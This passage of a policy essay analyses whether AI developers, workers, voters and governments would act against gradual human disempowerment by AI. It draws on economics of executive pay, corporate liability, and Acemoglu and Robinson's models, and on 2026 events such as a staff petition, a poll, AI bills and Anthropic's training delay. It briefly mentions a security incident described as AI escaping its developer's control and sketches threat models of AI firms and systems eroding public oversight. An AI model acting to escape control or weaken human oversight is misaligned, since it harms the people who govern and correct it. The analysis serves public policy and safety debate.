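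The researchers disagree about why the banks took such large risks. Bhagat and Bolton side with Bebchuk and colleagues and blame pay that rewarded risk-taking. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the executives did not see the danger, since executives who expected a crash would have sold many more of their shares. Share sales can't settle this, because people who receive most of their pay in shares usually sell some of them, as many employees of AI companies have. The steady selling doesn't necessarily mean that executives lacked faith in their banks, as Maclean's suggests. An executive could also have been both overconfident and well protected.

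Neither explanation helps the shared-fate argument. If the bankers didn't foresee the crash, their large stakes didn't make them examine the risks more carefully. If they partly suspected it, the cash they had put aside made it easier to carry on. Anthropic's founders still own nearly all their shares, so their position is closer to the bankers' in 2007 than to the Sacklers' in 2018, and the bankers' holdings did not make their banks safer.

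A large shareholding also aligns an executive's interests with those of other shareholders, who keep all the profit when a risky loan pays off but can lose only what they invested if the bank fails. Lenders and taxpayers bear the rest of the losses. The executive may therefore take more risk than society would want, which could explain why the banks whose chief executives were best aligned with shareholders did no better than the others.

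### Paying executives later

One response is to defer executives' bonuses, promising them now and paying them years later if nothing has gone wrong. A company can also take back a bonus it has already paid, called a clawback, or make executives' shares vest more slowly.

Bhagat and Bolton propose an especially strict version, in which banks would pay bonuses only in shares and options that executives could not sell or exercise until two to four years after leaving the job. Under this rule, the banker in the example would have received no cash from his new shares. He would have owned 2.6 million shares when the bank failed and lost them all.

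Locking up executives' shares would help if they had taken risks because they could sell in time. It would help much less if Fahlenbrach and Stulz are right that executives didn't see the danger, because being unable to sell would then give them little reason to act differently. Bhagat and Bolton's data also come from bankers who were free to sell, so we can't tell from them how bankers would behave under the proposed rule.

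Regulators have adopted milder versions. European Union rules generally require banks to hold back at least 40% of senior staff's bonuses for several years. It is hard to tell whether this has made banks safer, because regulators also made them hold more capital over the same period. US stock exchanges require listed companies to take back executives' bonuses based on accounts that the companies later had to correct. That rule would not apply to an AI company that harmed people but reported its profits accurately.

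Bhagat and Bolton's rule would be far stricter than AI companies' current lock-ups. Under a rule like this, an Anthropic founder who stayed until 2032 could not start selling shares again until 2034 at the earliest, instead of in 2027. A founder who expected AI to ruin the company by then would have a strong financial reason to prevent it.

The rule would have drawbacks. A founder who became frightened could get her money out only by resigning, so the rule might push out the people most worried about the danger and leave the company to people who were less worried. It could also make a slowdown more expensive for her.

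The bigger problem is that a banker with locked-up shares loses money when his bank fails, while a founder whose company profited from gradual disempowerment would get richer by waiting. To restrain her, deferred pay would have to shrink as other people lost influence. A contract would need some way to measure that loss, and the available measures are poor. Employment, for example, could fall because people chose to retire early, or hold steady while workers lost bargaining power.

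### Making companies pay sooner

The law can also try to make the company bear the cost sooner. Shapira and Zingales see three problems with larger fines, the obvious remedy after DuPont. Juries tend to base punitive damages on how rich a company is, not on how likely it was to escape punishment. A company can't pay more than it has. Larger fines also give a company more to gain by hiding what it knows.

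They would rather shorten the delay. If DuPont had paid ten years earlier, its payments would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and doing nothing would have made sense only if the chance of having to pay was below 7.4%. Payment could have come sooner, since about 16 of the 33 years passed after the pollution had started to become public. But an earlier payment is larger in present value, so it too would give a company more reason to keep secrets unless regulators became better at finding them.

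Courts could make delay less profitable by charging compound interest at roughly the rate at which the company borrows, as Shapira and Zingales propose. With simple interest of 5% a year, a company that causes $100 million of harm and pays 20 years later pays $200 million. If it had invested the original $100 million at the 9.8% available in 1984, it would have about $650 million by then, so it would gain about $450 million by waiting. Shapira and Zingales also suggest that judges could restrict dividends before a case is over, which might have kept several billion dollars inside Purdue.

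Their main proposal is to pay informants. Under a US law against defrauding the government, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% of the penalty. Nothing similar covers pollution. Dozens of people at DuPont knew about C8, but one later admitted, "I wasn't about to go against the paycheck that supported my family." The story became public partly because an employee of 3M, which supplied the chemical, warned the regulator. 3M then announced that it would stop making C8, which helped the farmers' lawyer work out what had killed the cattle.

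A reward for informants might matter even more at an AI company, where part of a large penalty could be worth more than the unvested stock that gives an engineer a reason to keep quiet. But the reward depends on someone having broken a law, and a company that openly sells AI to replace call-centre staff has nothing for an informant to reveal.

**Strict liability** makes a company pay for harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Victims don't have to prove carelessness, which can be very difficult when only the company understands its product. Strict liability would probably not have made DuPont pay much sooner, because the residents' main problems were finding out about C8 and showing that it had made them ill. West Virginia's rule on medical monitoring did more to speed up payment. Residents still had to show that DuPont had been negligent, but they could claim as soon as it had exposed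 them to a risk, without waiting to fall ill. In Minnesota, which had no such rule, a case against 3M over the same chemical stalled.

**Compulsory insurance** could bring the cost forward even further, because a company pays premiums before anything goes wrong. If DuPont had needed insurance in 1984, and an insurer had seen a 1% chance each year of a $1 billion claim, the premium would have been at least $10 million a year. An incinerator that removed nine-tenths of the risk would have saved $9 million a year in premiums and cost about $1 million a year to run. The managers would have had a reason to build it immediately, even if they expected to retire long before anyone sued.

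The insurer could set that premium only if it knew about C8, and DuPont was hiding what it knew. An insurer might have insisted on its own tests before offering a policy, and those tests would have been useful in themselves. But insurers can't cover every disaster. American law requires nuclear operators to carry insurance but also limits what they would owe after an accident, and an AI catastrophe could be far larger than a nuclear one. Insurance is much more promising for moderate accidents, such as OpenAI's security breach in July 2026, because the victims can be identified and someone could pay for the damage.

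Both tools are poorly suited to gradual disempowerment. If a developer's AI helps an employer replace 500 people, those people have lost their jobs to lawful competition, and courts don't normally award damages for that. No single sale does much to weaken workers or voters as a whole, so even a sympathetic judge would struggle to say how much each developer owed. Strict liability would spare claimants from having to prove carelessness, but they would still need to show an injury that the law recognises.

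Shapira and Zingales also discuss a rule that applies before any harm has happened. The law now treats most chemicals as safe until someone proves otherwise. They would keep this presumption for chemicals that break down and reverse it for those that persist, because no one can undo the damage if a persistent chemical turns out to be dangerous. By the same reasoning, developers would have to show that a use of AI was safe if it might permanently weaken people's control over the state, while easily reversible uses could go ahead. The European Union has already taken a more cautious approach to persistent chemicals, but Shapira and Zingales report that it hasn't yet led to effective regulation.

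### When no one is left to collect

These cases are a biased sample. Researchers know about DuPont, Purdue and the banks because things went badly wrong and investigators later opened their files. A company that dropped a dangerous product in 1984 because its managers feared a lawsuit in 2017 would have left little to study. The cases show that harm can fail to deter decision-makers when it reaches them late, but not how often this happens.

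AI developers also differ from DuPont in talking openly about the danger. The heads of AI companies give interviews about the chance of catastrophe, whereas DuPont depended on secrecy, and its lawyer held workshops on what employees should avoid writing down. Governments can therefore act much earlier than West Virginia's regulators did, and a developer could hardly claim later that no one had warned it.

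But in every one of these cases, someone could still make the company or its owners pay. The Sacklers had $11 billion and good lawyers, and they still faced attorneys general from 55 states and territories and a judge who could order the sale of a house. DuPont had to hand over its emails. Lehman's executives lost the value of the shares they still held because creditors could enforce their claims. If people had lost their influence over governments before the consequences reached a developer, a court might still exist but be unable to make the developer obey it, or it might depend on the developer's own AI to examine the evidence. An executive who expected this would have little reason to fear a lawsuit in 2035, however large the damages.

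Dependence on a company can weaken the people it harms, as happened on a small scale around DuPont's plant. DuPont was the biggest employer there and by far the most important advertiser in the local press. Local journalists refused to cover the story, and some attacked the people who had sued. When members of the farming family entered a restaurant, other customers walked out. A state official signed an agreement that let DuPont delay the case, then joined the consulting firm that DuPont hired to carry out the agreement. Residents could still vote and go to court, but many had too much to lose by opposing DuPont.

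Help came largely from outsiders who didn't depend on DuPont for their living: a lawyer whose large firm could pay him through almost 20 years of litigation, national newspapers, and the federal environmental regulator. If a whole country relied on a few AI companies for its jobs, taxes and news, its citizens might have to look for help abroad, and a foreign court could collect only from companies with assets within its reach.

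## Who could still intervene while developers are unharmed?

In 2026, staff at AI companies, members of Congress and a group of nonprofits tried to slow AI development or bring it under more control. Nearly all of them acted because they expected harm. The people AI had probably hurt already, such as graduates who couldn't find office work, took little organised part in these efforts.

Workers and citizens who lost out early would have a reason to intervene but might be losing the ability to do so. Developers could still intervene, but they would have little reason to while their sales were rising.

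### The Collingridge dilemma

The British academic David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. Once they can see the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In the early 1900s, for example, a British royal commission thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they raised on untarred roads. By the time people understood what cars did to cities and the air, millions lived in places where they could hardly manage without a car.

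Suppose a call-centre company has 1,000 staff and uses AI to replace 100 of them. If the government then restricts such systems, the company can rehire 100 people within a few months. By the time it has replaced 900, it has also closed offices, lost its trainers and cut its prices to match competitors that also automated. The same restriction would then force it to rebuild most of the business. The intervention window closes when costs like these become higher than people will accept.

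It helps that, unlike with the early car, many people predicted the danger of AI, including some who were building it. But they disagree about which harm to expect and when. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall in hiring of young people is due to AI, so a politician who doesn't want to act can reasonably ask for more evidence.

Collingridge was mainly concerned with how hard a technology becomes to change. Under gradual disempowerment, the people who had learned most about the harm would also be losing their ability to demand change. Collingridge advised preferring technologies and policies that people can easily reverse if they go badly. For instance, a ministry might keep enough trained officials to run its benefits system without AI, though it would be paying for staff it rarely needed.

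### Why elites sometimes share power

If developers and officials hold most of the power, people who are losing theirs need a way to make them share it. In the nineteenth century, the rich in most Western countries gave the vote to poorer people, who then taxed them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the rich did this because they feared revolution and because the poor didn't trust their promises.

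An example shows how their model works. Suppose 80 poor people earn 10 a year each, and 20 rich people earn 110 each and control the government. In some years the poor are organised well enough to overthrow it. A revolution would destroy 60% of the economy, leaving the poor with 15 a year each and the rich with nothing.

The rich can prevent a revolution in two ways. They can share some of their income during the dangerous year, but everyone knows they will stop when the danger passes. Or they can give everyone the vote permanently. The poor majority would then tax all incomes at 40% every year and divide the money equally, which would give each poor person 18. (In this example, a higher rate would drive people into work the government can't tax.)

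| How often the poor can threaten revolution | Their average income if the rich share only in dangerous years | What the rich do |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | Nothing |
| One year in ten | At most 10.8 | Extend the vote, because the poor would rather revolt than accept 10.8 |
| Nine years in ten | Up to 17.2 | Share just enough income to prevent a revolution, and keep power |

So the poor can win the vote when they are only rarely a threat to the rich. If they are nearly always a threat, they win only money, because they can trust the rich to keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the best-developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state while its old elite kept control, whereas Britain and France extended the vote.

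British history fits the model fairly well. Riots spread through the countryside in 1830, and the next year the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." In the 1850s Parliament saw no need for further reform and rejected several proposals. After an economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park in 1866, the Reform Act of 1867 expanded the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Income inequality, which had risen for decades, fell sharply between 1871 and 1901.

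Other explanations include changing values, competition between factions of the elite, and pressure from the middle class. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all three probably contributed. They also call the evidence from the United States, where many leading developers are based, more mixed. And winning the vote doesn't guarantee a share of the wealth. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, finds that democracy has no consistent effect on inequality after tax.

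People in today's democracies can already vote, so the equivalent concession would be some other lasting control over AI, such as a public body that could halt the training of a dangerous system. The threat's frequency is constant in the model, but the same reasoning applies when people can see the threat fading. If workers knew they would soon be unable to strike effectively, they would have little reason to trust a promise of payments later. Developers and governments would then have to offer something more permanent while workers could still cause trouble, and the model predicts no concessions once workers have no leverage.

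It also assumes that nobody can take the vote away. Acemoglu and Robinson justify this by pointing out that excluding people becomes difficult after they have formed political parties. A government with automated police and an economy that no longer needed workers might find it much easier, so people might lose a vote they had won when they were stronger.

### Why rulers sometimes block a technology

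Someone powerful could also block a harmful technology. *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that rulers block a technology when it threatens their political power, rather than just their income. In 1850 the Russian Empire had only 501 km of railway, while the United States had 14,518 km and Britain had 9,797 km.

Their model describes a monopolist that controls the government and faces a rival with better technology. The monopolist blocks the rival if

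(q − s) × T + M − s × R > C

where

- **q** is its chance of keeping power if it blocks the technology;
- **s** is its chance of keeping power if it doesn't;
- **T** is what it can take from citizens while in power;
- **M** is its profit from the old technology;
- **R** is the tax it could collect from the rival; and
- **C** is the cost of blocking.

Suppose T is 100, M is 10, R is 20 and C is 5. If the monopolist has a 90% chance of keeping power either way, the left side is −8, so the monopolist lets the rival in and taxes it. If the new technology would cut the monopolist's chance of keeping power to 50%, the left side is 40, and the monopolist blocks the rival. In this example, a fall from 90% to just below 79% is enough to change the decision.

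The model helps explain why the Luddites failed. They were skilled weavers who lost their work to machines but lacked the political power to stop them. British landowners had power and also stood to lose money from industry, but they didn't resist it, because they expected to keep control of Parliament. In Russia and Austria-Hungary, rulers feared that railways would bring revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson say their explanation of why these countries differed is speculative.

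If workers lose leverage first and developers lose it last, this model predicts little resistance from anyone who could stop AI. Workers, like the Luddites, would have reason to resist but not enough power to stop it. Developers would have the power to stop but would expect to gain money and influence by continuing. Government officials are the most likely exception, because they might act if AI threatened their own control. The US government's orders against Anthropic in 2026 partly fit this, though the apparent reason for the June order was a safety flaw.

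Foreign competition can make rulers less willing to block a technology. Russia's tsars changed their policy on industry after defeat in the Crimean War showed them how vulnerable their backwardness had made them. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2002) includes this effect in a later model. In 2026, President Trump gave a similar reason for opposing an AI slowdown, saying that China would gain an advantage.

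The 2002 model also predicts that elites block a technology when political competition is limited and the technology threatens their power. They are unlikely to block it if competition is strong, or if they are so secure that it doesn't threaten them. In these models, though, citizens generally benefit from the technology and the ruler is the one who blocks it. If most voters want AI to slow down, political competition could push officials to restrict it.

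*Leave it to losers*, a 2013 blog post, criticises Acemoglu's models for seeming to fit any outcome, since they explain some cases by the appeasement of political losers and others by revolution. This is a fair reason to be wary of using the models to forecast what will happen to AI. They are more useful for deciding what to look for, such as whether the people asking for change can threaten anyone and whether those in charge fear losing their positions.

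The Luddites, who appear in both of the 2000 papers, failed to stop the machines, but their riots helped to open up politics as part of the unrest that preceded the reform of 1832. Most workers still couldn't vote after the reform, and they gained more later partly because factories continued to need them. Workers replaced by AI might not have that advantage.

### What people did in 2026

In July, employees of AI companies published Pacing the Frontier, a petition for tools to control the pace of automated AI research. Its 1,386 signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist, and senior staff at Google DeepMind and Meta. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, wrote that people should build the tools "before we need them". This is close to Collingridge's advice, because having the tools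 ready would make it easier to change course later.

The signatories mostly wrote about AI advancing faster than people could understand or control it, so the petition is weaker evidence of concern about a slow loss of influence. Its timing does fit the idea of using leverage before losing it, since AI will probably be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027 if Lifland and colleagues are right. But the signatories didn't threaten to do anything if their request was refused. A promise by 1,000 of them to resign unless their employers accepted limits would have been much harder to ignore.

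The public was also worried. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share wanted it to prioritise protecting workers. Only about half thought the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

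Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. He still had his job but worried about losing it, and could imagine self-driving trucks running on the motorway all day and night. The poll's main figures don't separate people like him from those who had already lost work to AI, and don't show how many people would change their vote over AI. Few respondents thought either party would handle AI better, which makes it harder for voters to know which party to reward.

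Congress responded slowly. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that had appeared by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

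- **The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act** would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let officials limit how quickly a company's models improve and require people to keep overseeing the research.

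The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving the public lasting control over the pace of AI. But most of its measures would take effect 18 months after signing, which means July 2028 if the president signed it in January 2027. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI will probably be able to replace the best researchers before then. The main exception to the delay is the Commerce Secretary's power to halt development by emergency order, which would start almost immediately.

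On November 12, nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen sued in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' own warnings about AI's threat to humanity.

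A lawsuit like this may be hard to bring over harm that hasn't happened yet. Since 2004, private parties suing under California's main unfair competition law have had to show that they have already lost money or property. To prevent a greater future harm, they may need to sue over a smaller past loss. People whom AI has already harmed could therefore help those who are only worried about it make their case in court.

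### How much did Anthropic's delay achieve?

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model from November to January is the clearest case of a developer slowing down before it was harmed. It announced the delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

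Neither of Acemoglu and Robinson's models predicts this, because Anthropic was gaining money and influence and no one had forced it to act. But the effect on AI progress was probably small. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Researchers can keep improving their methods even if one model starts six weeks late.

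Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei proposed that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) The table gives their median estimates and Lifland's.

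| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Start pretraining one model six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | No estimate |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research | AI automates AI research about 2 weeks later, and nearly all office work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| Wait 60–90 days | AI automates AI research about 2 months later, and nearly all office work 3.5–5 months later | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later, with a 60-day wait |

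A waiting period has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is usually only slightly worse. The estimates for this measure also assume that companies apply it throughout the transition. Both sets of estimates come from the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that the model is right. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two", which none of these measures would provide.

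Olle Häggström, the mathematician who criticised the case for accelerating AI, had compared the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50 km/h. After reading about the 14-day wait, he raised that estimate to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

Other developers would also have to slow down for Anthropic's sacrifice to gain much time.

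Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether Amodei should have so much say over the pace, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. By the end of November, Amodei was asking for the government to be able to block both releases and internal training, which sounds considerably tougher than the draft bill. Lawmakers will learn more from which bills Anthropic supports when those bills come to a vote.

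### Who acted before they were harmed?

The five developments came mainly from people who expected harm.

| Development in 2026 | People behind it | Had AI harmed them? | Effect by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff petition, July | Employees and leaders of AI companies | Mostly not, but they expected wider harm | Publicity, but no binding limits |
| AP-NORC poll, October | The US public | Some perhaps, but many were worried about the future | Evidence of support for regulation |
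| Bills in Congress | Politicians responding to voters and experts | Mostly not | None was law |
| Lawsuit, November | Nonprofits | They mainly wanted to prevent future harm | No halt to development |
| Training delay, November | Anthropic's leaders | No | A delay of perhaps a few days to dangerous capabilities |

People tried to change course without waiting for a disaster, which is encouraging for anyone who thinks foresight can work. But the easiest responses were the most common. Signing a petition or answering a poll takes a few minutes, and a politician can introduce a bill without expecting it to pass.

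Security incidents also influenced some of these people. After OpenAI's breach in July, politicians and the public were acting partly on a real example of AI escaping its developer's control. A slow fall in hiring had produced no comparable reaction.

### How early harm could help people intervene

The strongest reason for optimism is that people can vote without a job. People in today's democracies already have the vote, which British workers in 1830 still had to win. Pensioners rarely strike, and many pay little tax on earnings, but politicians still compete for their support. An accountant who loses her job could have as much influence at the polling station as before, and more time to campaign.

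If AI raised US unemployment by 3 percentage points, about 5 million more people would be out of work. In 2016, fewer than 80,000 votes across three states decided the presidential election.

Early harm would also ease half of Collingridge's dilemma, the difficulty of foreseeing a technology's harms before society depends on it. If AI hurt accountants in 2027 while hospitals and ministries still relied mainly on people, voters would have a clear warning before most of society depended on AI. Harm that arrived everywhere at once would give no such warning. So it may not matter much that developers suffer last, provided others suffer early enough and can force developers to change.

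Governments can act quickly when they want to. The June order against Anthropic took effect almost immediately, without a new law. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027. Politicians in both parties have reason to expect AI to matter in the 2028 presidential election, and a government that feared losing it might not wait 18 months.

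Norway offers some support for this view, because its citizens have kept their power despite its oil wealth. But Norway still needs its workers, so it can't show what would happen if votes were citizens' only source of power.

### How early harm could leave people unable to act

The strongest objection is that votes work partly because other kinds of power back them. If a president ignored an election, civil servants could refuse to cooperate, workers could strike and soldiers could disobey. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, elites gave people the vote because they feared what would happen otherwise. If AI could run the offices, factories and police, people might still vote, but a government would risk much less by ignoring the result or making sure that every candidate was acceptable to AI companies.

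Voters could lose the power to intervene even if elections remained fair. Developers already spend money on campaigns, and a government might come to depend on their taxes and on their models for defence. Suppose voters elected a president who promised to shut down the largest models. Officials might tell her that this would cut tax revenue by a third, shut down hospitals' booking systems and leave the country weaker than China. She could reasonably decide to keep the models running.

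Payments could also weaken the pressure for lasting control. While workers could still strike, a government might offer a generous income to everyone who lost their job. Most would have good reason to accept, since the money would pay the rent straight away and who controls AI would seem abstract by comparison. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, workers who posed a constant threat would win money instead of power. If AI then advanced quickly, they could go from posing a constant threat to posing none, with little time in between to demand something permanent.

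Workers would also find it harder to act together than the model implies. The model treats the poor as a single player, which leaves out the possibility that each may stay at home because she expects the others to. An experienced engineer whose pay is still rising may feel she has little in common with a graduate who can't find her first job. By the time AI threatens the engineer's job, the graduate may have spent years outside the workforce and have no union or savings.

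Time is probably the biggest obstacle. Britain took almost a century to get from the Reform Act of 1832 to equal voting rights for women in 1928, and its workers remained useful throughout. If AI can replace the best researchers in 2027 and most office workers soon afterwards, much of this will have happened before the next US president takes office in January 2029. Trump can't run for a third term, so voters' disapproval of how he has handled AI (67% in the October poll) threatens his party more than him. He can also veto bills that Congress passes before he leaves office.

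In late 2026, people in the leading democracies still had most of the means to intervene. Total US payroll employment was still growing, elections were competitive and governments needed taxes from wages. If the transition takes decades, the evidence favours the optimistic case, because visible harm could lead to several rounds of elections and new laws. If it takes only two or three years, most of those harmed first would have too little time to organise, and the outcome would depend much more on officials and developers who acted on a forecast.

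Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning suggests that workers should care about the kind of concession they win as well as its size. A promise of a basic income in 2030 would depend on the goodwill of whoever was in power by then. A law that took effect in 2027 and let an independent body halt training would be worth more to them, especially if people rather than AI systems ran that body and could physically shut down the data centres. Workers would have the most power to demand such a law while employers still needed them, but many would also see the least reason to demand it then.
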